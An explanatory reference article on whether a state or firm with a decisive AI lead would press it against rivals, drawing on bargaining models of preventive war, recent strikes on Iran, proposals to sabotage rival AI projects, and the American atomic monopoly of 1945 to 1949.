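# Why leading states and firms might decline to press a temporary AI advantage

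## What a decisive AI lead is and what pressing it would mean

A few countries and companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and several American companies say they aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. One competitor may get there well before the rest. Much of the writing about that possibility deals with how frightened rivals would react, or with the danger that the leader loses control of its own systems. A narrower question is whether the leader would use its advantage against everyone else while it lasted or hold back, and why. The answer depends a good deal on definitions, and writers use the main terms in different ways.

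### Leads, windows and decisive leads

An AI lead is a margin in AI capability over all rivals, which may last months or years. The window of advantage is the period in which the leader can use that margin before a rival catches up.

A short lead when technology is advancing quickly can matter more than a long lead when it is advancing slowly. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) claims, while admitting he is not a historian, that on several occasions in the last 300 years one state could have conquered the entire world as it had stood thirty years earlier. If AI drives progress at 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year technology gap shrinks to between three years and about four months. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate at 30% or more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges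 this sort of reasoning (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI at human level across a wide range of tasks). A very advanced system might dominate rivals who have today's AI but not rivals who are one step behind. Rivals who can steal the leading model and know how to use it may never fall further behind than that.

A decisive AI lead is one large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and stay dominant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The holder might use it to build what Bostrom called a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world that is strong enough to solve every major global coordination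 problem. Grace separates the question of whether a project will gain the advantage from the question of whether it will use it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later definition, from a forthcoming work by Coates, under which the holder can get the outcomes it wants "across all levers of power" and can stay in that position permanently. A state that could overrun the world this year but would lose control in ten years might satisfy the 2014 definition but would fail the later one. It would also have to consider what the others would do to it once they recovered.

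Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to rule the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can already wreck a rival it has no means of governing.

To ask whether a leader would hold back, we need a definition of decisive advantage that keeps ability separate from will, as Bostrom's does. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay that surveys possible routes to domination, adds will as a condition. It counts an actor as having the advantage only if the actor also has the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, because a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, gives its owner almost nothing. This condition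 makes sense for ranking threats, but it settles the question of restraint by definition, since a government that could dominate the world but never would is counted as having no decisive advantage.

Experts disagree about whether AI could give anyone a decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up all later military innovation. They think a state that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that AI will free any state from the threat of nuclear attack on its cities. Patell and Guest call it "not at all clear" that a decisive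 advantage is possible. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, and found nobody confident of predicting the outcome. The choice of whether to press a lead is worth studying even if the doubters are right, because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, notes that even a fantasy of a disarming strike can move governments to act.

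### Three ways of using a lead

A leader can outgrow its rivals, coerce them, or disarm or conquer them.

Outgrowing means using AI to produce more and invent faster than anyone else, without threatening anybody. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how capable AI systems could do the work of skilled employees, turning capital into labour and putting the countries with the most AI chips ahead economically. Outgrowing does not count as pressing a lead, however large the resulting inequality. Wealth also does not automatically turn into control. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, stresses that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to tasks where it is worth its cost, and that turning it into power might sometimes be unworkable.

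Coercion means threatening harm to extract concessions. It fits what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can subdue adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stays intact, for instance with a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure suddenly and completely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which an actor can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which opponents could neutralise if they knew of them. A leader can threaten with a public capability and perhaps never use it, but a covert one is useless as a threat, so the leader can gain from it only by using it.

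Disarming a rival means destroying its ability to resist, and conquest adds rule over its territory or government. A leader trying to disarm a nuclear power would target its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues list some technologies that might make this possible: sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, and missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survive. They call the resulting position a "strategic monopoly". Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the leader uses its advantage to undermine another country's survival.

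Pressing a lead covers coercion, disarmament, conquest and subversion. Subversion includes sabotaging a rival's AI projects, which IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes as one thing a state far enough ahead could do on the way to military superiority. Pressing differs from outgrowing in that the leader sets out to coerce or defeat its rivals rather than merely surpassing them, though the line is sometimes blurred. A country that sells AI services to half the world is outgrowing its competitors, but it begins to press if it threatens to cut off a customer unless that customer changes its foreign policy.

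Gaining a decisive lead is also distinct from using it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* lists outgrowing the rest of the world as one possible route, alongside "wonder weapons" and the undermining of second-strike forces. A state could therefore gain a decisive lead without having pressed its rivals, and only then have to choose whether to use it against them. This is one reason rivals may find even peaceful growth alarming.

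### Restraint, inability and deterrence

If a leader has not dominated its rivals, it may have been unable to, feared the response, or chosen not to, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

Britain in the early Industrial Revolution is an example of a leader that wanted to keep its technology to itself but couldn't. It passed laws to stop the technology from leaving the country, but, as Kokotajlo recalls the history, spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise.

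Nuclear deterrence protects North Korea. Fearon notes that its population is 7 percent of the United States' and its economy minuscule by comparison, and that before nuclear weapons existed such a state would have been basically helpless against a determined major power. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. A leading state that is deterred could still attack, but it expects retaliation to do it more harm than the attack would do it good. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described nuclear deterrence as a key check on even technologically very powerful states.

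Restraint means choosing not to press a lead that one could press. The usual example is the United States when it alone had atomic bombs. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the same interview, attributes the American decision not to attempt world conquest to ethical, political and normative constraints. The motive is harder to establish than the outcome, because the government may also have doubted that its bombs would be enough. The case is still informative because no rival could have responded with atomic bombs of its own.

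The distinction matters because inability and deterrence constrain a leader less as its lead grows. Patell and Guest observe that a decisive advantage requires the leader to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below disastrous levels. A leader that has done this is by definition neither unable to press its advantage nor deterred from doing so, and only its restraint protects everyone else.

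"Restraint" has other meanings in related debates. Patell and Guest use it to mean a strategy of not posing an existential threat to adversaries. By that definition, a leader that used AI to blackmail other countries over trade but left them intact could still count as restrained, whereas under the definition used here it is pressing its lead. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses the word for an American foreign policy of limited commitments abroad.

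### Who could press a lead

Governments control the armies, but companies build the most capable AI in the United States. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

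A firm acting alone would still be in a weak position to coerce anyone. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, usually only nation-states can hold capabilities that work as open threats. A company would depend on secrecy. The essay's example is a hidden drone swarm, which is useful to an AI laboratory only while the state does not know about it. In the discussion under Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

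The remaining possibility is that a government uses a firm's systems, which Patell and Guest treat as a realistic path. The American government already buys most of its weapons from contractors, and it has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, for military uses of AI. The firms can stay independent throughout. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and the two groups may disagree about what the system is for. Foreign governments may not distinguish between a firm and its home government. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

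### When pressing pays

A leader deciding whether to press compares a gamble with an alternative. The following condition is this reference's own sketch, not an established model. Pressing pays when

$$pG - (1-p)L - C > V$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *G* the gain from success, *L* the loss if the attempt fails, *C* the cost that the leader bears even if it succeeds, and *V* the value of not pressing. *V* includes whatever the leader would get by outgrowing its rivals in peace. Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of success at which the gamble is worth taking:

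$$p > \frac{V + C + L}{G + L}$$

Let *G* = 100, *V* = 40 and *C* = 10, in arbitrary units. If failure brings nuclear retaliation and *L* = 500, pressing is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds about 0.92. If failure is a tolerable setback and *L* = 50, the threshold drops to about 0.67.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar condition for a nuclear first strike. In the letters used above, the attacker is indifferent when *pG* − (1−*p*)*L* − *C* = 0. The minimum prize that would justify a strike rises with the damage from a failed strike, and rises further as a credible second strike pushes *p* towards zero. In that model, waiting is worth zero because the waiting side survives but gains nothing. A different value for waiting can change the decision. With *L* = 500 and a 90% chance of success, the gamble in the example has an expected value of 30, so a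 leader would take it if waiting were worth zero but not if peace were worth 40.

The sketch assumes a single, risk-neutral decision-maker who gets one attempt. *p* is the leader's own estimate, and *V* also depends on what the leader expects. If the leader thinks its rivals will soon catch up and press their own advantage, *V* falls, and at *V* = 0 the threshold for *L* = 500 falls from 0.92 to 0.85. Each force that might hold a leader back mainly changes one of the sketch's terms or who makes the decision.

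| Term | Forces that act mainly on it |
|---|---|
| *p*, chance of success | Uncertainty about how large the lead is and how long it will last |
| *L*, loss if the attempt fails | Nuclear and cyber retaliation |
| *C*, cost even of success | The expense and bloodshed of preventive war (war begun now to avoid facing a stronger rival later); taboos; the law against conquest |
| *G*, gain from success | Limited aims and moral objections |
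| *V*, value of not pressing | Commercial interest in selling the technology |
| Who decides | Domestic checks: people or bodies inside the leading state whose refusal can stop or delay an act |

When success is certain (*p* = 1), the loss from failure drops out and the condition for pressing becomes *G* − *C* > *V*. In the example, *G* − *C* is 90 and *V* is 40, so pressing is clearly the better choice. With the other figures unchanged, a leader certain of success would hold back only if the gain fell from 100 to 50, the cost of success rose from 10 to 60, or the value of peace rose from 40 to 90.

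## Why states seldom launch preventive wars

Even the winner of a war loses soldiers, money and trade. These losses are a large part of *C* in the sketch above, and they are the most familiar reason for a powerful state to leave its rivals alone. Yet several theorists hold that a temporary lead makes war more likely, because a state that expects a rival to overtake it can fight now on good terms or deal later with a stronger opponent. Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) traces the motive for preventive war to a state's belief that it is losing power relative to a rising adversary, and to its fear of what will follow. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) calls this situation a closing window, which tempts leaders to cut diplomacy short. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) goes furthest, arguing that dominant military powers start most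 major wars, and do so because they foresee a steep decline.

If these writers are right, the holder of an AI lead that lasts only months would have more reason to attack than a state whose advantage is eroding over decades. But states have seen their advantages eroding many times, and they have usually not attacked.

### War as a commitment problem

Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so two states that both understand the likely outcome should be able to agree on a division that leaves each better off than a war would. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why they sometimes fail to, even when neither has secrets from the other. He assumes that the states divide a flow of benefits each period and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either state can use force to lock in an expected share of the flow, but force destroys some of the flow,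 and the share each could lock in changes as power shifts.

Suppose the rival is weak today but will be strong tomorrow. To avoid war, it would like to promise the leader generous terms for years to come. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the site Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer such a guarantee to a war, but both know it becomes worthless once the rising state is dominant. The rival can credibly offer only what it holds today, plus any future benefits it could not take by force. If the leader can get more than that by fighting, it fights.

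In a simple example, a leader and its rival contest two periods worth 100 each, and one war settles both. The leader's chance of winning is 0.8 now and 0.2 in the second period, and war costs each side 10. Attacking now gives the leader 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. Under peace, the rival can give up all of the first period, worth 100. But in the second period the rival could get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so it will not accept less, which leaves the leader at most 30. The leader attacks because peace is worth at most 130 to it.

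If war costs each side 30, attacking yields the leader only 130. The rival would also get less by fighting in the second period, only 50, so it can credibly leave the leader the other 50. Peace can now be worth 150 to the leader, so it holds back. The leader's choice changes when the cost to each side reaches 20.

Powell states the general condition for a breakdown into war as

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

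State 1 is the rising state and state 2 the declining one. *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are what each could secure by force starting at time *t*, *B* is the total value of the flow, and *δ* is the weight that both put on the next period relative to the present one. The left side measures how fast power is shifting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left over once each state has received as much as it could get by fighting. For very patient states, and a single shift in power, the condition reduces to

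$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

where *Δ* is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys.

If war destroys 10% of the benefits, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause it. If war destroys 30%, the shift has to exceed about 43 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. The speed of the shift also matters. A shift of 60 points in one jump would cause war if war destroyed 30% of the benefits, but the same shift spread evenly over six periods would not cause it even if war destroyed only 10%.

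The prospect of heavy losses therefore keeps the peace between states that would otherwise fight. But a decisive lead reduces the losses that the leading state would suffer. Some variations on the example show how.

| Case | Leader's payoff from attacking now | Leader's best payoff from peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs each side 10 | 150 | 130 | War |
| War costs each side 30 | 130 | 150 | Peace |
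| The leader's cost falls from 30 to 5; the rival's stays at 30 | 155 | 150 | War |
| War costs each side 30, but the leader is certain to win now | 170 | 150 | War |
| War costs each side 30, and the leader's chance stays at 0.8 in both periods | 130 | 200 | Peace |

In the last row the lead does not fade, so a leader confident of staying ahead has no preventive motive. This complicates the idea of a decisive lead, which by definition lasts. The danger comes from a leader that could win today but doubts that it could win next year.

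Peace in this model can amount to coercion. In the second row, the rival avoids an attack by surrendering everything it has in the first period. The losses from war give a leader a reason not to invade, but the leader can still use threats to press its advantage.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state that deters a rival must keep paying for the necessary forces indefinitely. If it expects this to cost more than eliminating the threat, it may prefer to fight. A long and very expensive AI race could create this motive even if neither country pulls ahead.

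### What the record contains

Nobody has a reliable count of preventive wars, because the label depends on motives that governments mix and disguise. Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* (2010) gives a rough upper limit on how common they are. He coded the motives behind 94 wars since 1648 that involved at least one great or rising power. Security, which would include preventive wars, made up 18% of the motives, compared with 58% for standing (rank and prestige). These are one scholar's judgements, and someone who shares Copeland's view of 1914 would code several large wars differently, though the wars in dispute are few.

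Attacks on nuclear programmes offer a better test, because a rival's first bomb is a large and sudden shift in power. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. A list of actual attacks alone would leave out every leader who considered attacking and declined. States were more likely to attack or consider it if they had previously fought a violent conflict with the country, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. A coming shift in power therefore mattered when the rising state was already an enemy, but was not enough on its own.

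Nine states built nuclear weapons after the United States did, and no attack stopped any of them in time. The United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse without going to war against the Soviet Union. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but the Soviets showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, and China tested a bomb the following month. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so a strike would have been less risky than most preventive attacks.

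In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it, and neither the shift nor the war takes place. If a state might be arming in secret, its adversary may attack without conclusive evidence, and the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is that the target was not arming. Their theory implies that preventive war may be rare and still be a powerful threat. Some of the peace in the record could reflect weaker states giving up weapons programmes for fear of attack, and that part would be weak evidence that stronger states have scruples about attacking.

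### Germany, Japan and Iraq

In 1914 Germany had perhaps the best army in Europe, but it expected to lose that advantage once Russia completed a large rearmament programme, due around 1917. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged him that spring to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted the war but let Russia mobilise first so that Russia would take the blame. Other historians spread the responsibility more widely. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg conceded in 1918 that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive. By the end of that year about two million German soldiers were dead and the monarchy had fallen.

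In 1941 Japan was much weaker than the United States. Its economy was a fraction of the size, and it had bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off supplies that summer. But it had a local advantage that it was about to lose. Its navy stood at roughly 70% of American strength, and Japanese planners expected the figure to drop to about 30% by 1944 as new American ships entered service. They hoped that early victories would lead to a settlement, though they did not count on conquering the United States, and they thought the alternative was slow economic strangulation. In terms of the payoff condition, *V* was so low that a poor gamble looked acceptable.

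The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits Debs and Monteiro's account and is their main illustration of it. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders promised to take opportunities to strike potential adversaries before they attacked, according to a study of pre-emptive and preventive strategies by RAND, an American research organisation. The Bush administration feared that Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles of such weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

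The administration also underestimated the cost of the war. At the end of 2002 the White House budget director suggested that it might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The Congressional Research Service later put the total through 2014 at about $815 billion, and nearly 4,500 American troops died. Heavy spending and casualties deter leaders only if they expect them, and governments that want a war tend to underestimate both.

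### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The stated aim was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build one within a year, perhaps within months. In March, however, the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that the intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building one. Iran did have more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The strikes were preventive because they targeted a capability that Iran might use later.

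The timing fits the model. In the preceding year Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, so attacking Iran had become much less dangerous. Iran fired missiles at Israel for twelve days. It also fired at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and no American died.

Officials disagreed about the results. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and in July the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years.

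Within eight months, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump's declared aims now went beyond the nuclear programme to include destroying Iran's missiles and navy, and he urged Iranians to take over their government. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different reason, closer to pre-emption. He said the United States knew Israel was about to attack, expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, and struck first to limit the casualties. The consequences for the attackers were worse this time. American service members died, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed, and Iranian missiles hit targets around the Gulf.

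Both campaigns weaken any claim that states no longer fight preventively. They also cast doubt on the worked example's assumption that one war settles both periods. If bombing delays a programme by only a year or two, the attacker must then attack again or accept the shift it was trying to prevent. A government that understood this in advance would be less keen to strike at all, or would make its first strike much larger.

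Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq in 2003. These wars show what strong states will do to weaker enemies when they expect no serious consequences. They are poor evidence about an attack on China, Russia or the United States, where *d* could easily exceed one half.

### Attacks to keep an AI lead and attacks for fear of one

A state might attack to keep its own AI lead or because it fears another state's. Germany, the United States and Israel were stronger than the countries they expected to become dangerous, while Japan was weaker overall and struck with a temporary local advantage. In an AI race, the leader might bomb or sabotage a rival's project to stop it from catching up, and the laggard might do the same to the leader's project before it is finished. Only the first is a failure of restraint by the leader, but the second also affects the leader's restraint, because a leader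 that expects an attack sees less value in waiting.

In a 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash built a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but thought a state was relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This judgement is based on scenarios, and nobody has data to measure how often such attacks would happen.

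A likely reason for this ranking is that the first state with AGI might have better weapons, better intelligence and less fear of retaliation. Its attack would therefore be more likely to succeed than one by a desperate laggard against a stronger opponent.

The framework has four main variables, as quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter, argues that attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, the laggard has time to catch up and the pressure to attack falls, much as it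 does in Powell's model when power shifts gradually. Clark warns that people who advise governments could make officials more willing to attack by convincing them that AI is immensely powerful.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found some support for that worry in a series of games about the day after AGI appears. Participants who believed that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Role-playing is weak evidence about what presidents do, but in these games the belief did change what participants advised.

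A preventive attack on a rival's AI program would face considerable practical obstacles. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that rival states could deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would also be too poor to justify a war, in part because AI has no obvious threshold at which to attack, whereas with uranium governments could watch enrichment levels.

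*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also describes a political obstacle. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the paper allows that they might risk such a war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's systems were visibly in an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. Complacency would therefore offer the least protection against preventive war when a lead looked most decisive.

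Secrecy could raise or lower the risk of a preventive attack. Poor visibility is dangerous on Debs and Monteiro's argument, because a state may attack on suspicion. Sarah Kreps makes a similar point about AI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, where she argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. IAPS expects China to follow American projects closely, since American security is unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. That would reduce the risk of an attack on a mistaken suspicion but give Beijing earlier notice of a real American breakthrough. IAPS also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence, and a government that shares those doubts has less reason to fear an American lead.

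States have options well short of war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse, while shared dangers such as loss of control over AI can make cooperation possible. The result depends on the payoffs Root assumes, but it is still a useful warning that the destructiveness of open war may lead the stronger state to choose covert attacks instead, which take fewer resources and are easier to deny.

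### The CNAS proposal

In August 2026 the idea of a preventive attack on an AI project reached a wide audience. In a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, recommended that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China got it first. He distinguishes four phases: both states pursuing AGI, one close to developing it, one alone possessing it, and both possessing it. He adds that these phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is hard to observe.

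TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's advice that a state that had fallen behind should try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Bombing was his last option, and he called it the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* highlights his remark that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. The published recommendation is to hold an exercise, although the headlines made the report sound like a call to attack.

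Most of the reaction was hostile. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It warned that the idea might enter official policy and noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Critics quoted by Azernews doubted that AGI was real enough to justify planning a war.

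TechRadar's second question matters most for the leader. The United States is currently ahead in AI, so the argument that a laggard may strike to avoid domination applies first to China. If the American government endorsed that argument, it would strengthen the case for an attack on its own AI projects.

Several proposals aim to make such attacks less attractive. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sorts them into denial (hardening and concealing facilities), punishment (threatening retaliation) and reassurance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whichever country is ahead. Clark cites RAND's advice to build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Patell and Guest favour reassurance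 and suggest that making adversaries more confident that the leader will not trample them might be enough to keep them from war. Hardening lowers an attacker's chance of success, while reassurance makes peace more valuable to a rival only if the rival believes the promise. Powell's model starts from the difficulty of making such a promise believable.

Most of these protections would weaken if a lead seemed decisive. Dispersed data centres and poor intelligence protect a laggard only until the leader's AI can find the sites and disable them all at once. If the leader can also prevent retaliation, *d* falls below the level needed to keep the peace. The remaining deterrent would be the money and lives lost in winning, and the Iraq war suggests that these losses can be large. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but most of the losses came during the years of occupation that followed.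 A leader would avoid much of this if it wanted only to destroy a rival's data centres, or if its AI could police a conquered country.

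## The American atomic monopoly and the war that was not fought

From August 1945 until August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, while its main rival worked to build them. In Powell's model, a leader in roughly that position attacks, but the United States did not. How strongly its choice suggests that a future AI leader would show restraint depends on what the bombs could have achieved at the time and why officials decided against war.

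### Bombs, aircraft and war plans

In September 1945, when the United States had material for one or two more bombs, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the request excessive. The stockpile did not reach 123 bombs until 1949.

The American numbers below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet ones are later estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

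| Year | American bombs | Total American yield (megatons) | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 150 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts of 32 American bombs in 1947 and 235 in 1949. By either count, the arsenal was very small for most of the monopoly.

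The United States would also have struggled to deliver the bombs it had. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, describe the Mark III, the production model of 1947, as too large, too heavy and too slow to assemble to make a good operational weapon. The first mass-produced bomb came only in March 1949. Avey (2019) reports in *Tempting Fate* that in 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble a bomb. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry atomic bombs. They all belonged to one group in New Mexico and had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized weapon to be effective.

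The war plans called for more than the military could carry out. Broiler, which *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) dates to 1947, assigned 34 bombs to 24 cities, including seven to Moscow, when the country had 13. The planners assumed they would have at least 100. Some of the crews would have had no way home. Trojan, introduced in January 1949, needed 147 bombs for 70 cities, and its successor, Offtackle, needed 220 for 104. In February 1950 a Pentagon evaluation group found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights in Offtackle, and expected it to lose half its bombers in a daylight raid.

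Planners made these mistakes partly because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the size of the stockpile from nearly everyone. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the commission, asked in a 1949 speech, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" The speech is described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Soviet leaders may have known more about the stockpile than many American generals did. Avey cites the historian Vojtech Mastny's judgement that Soviet intelligence supplied accurate figures.

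Even a flawless attack would probably not have won the war. In May 1949 a committee of six officers told the Joint Chiefs of Staff what Trojan's opening offensive would achieve if every bomb got through. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) predicted as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but not surrender. It concluded that the attack would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would slow it later. The Joint Chiefs agreed in general but called the psychological findings informed opinion.

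Western Europe was therefore in effect a hostage. By Avey's figures, about ten Western divisions faced 30 to 35 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe in March 1949, and the Soviet Union had another 135 to 140 at home. In November 1948 President Truman approved a policy paper, NSC 20/4, which said the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Some American estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but in Avey's view the West still could not have defended Europe.

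### The advocates of war

Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, proposed that the West press the Soviet Union to accept an international authority over atomic weapons and be ready to fight if it refused. In a 1948 letter he accepted that such a war would devastate Western Europe but still thought it worth fighting. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 television interview. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. Both men hoped that the threat would be enough, but even without a war, an ultimatum would have used the monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union.

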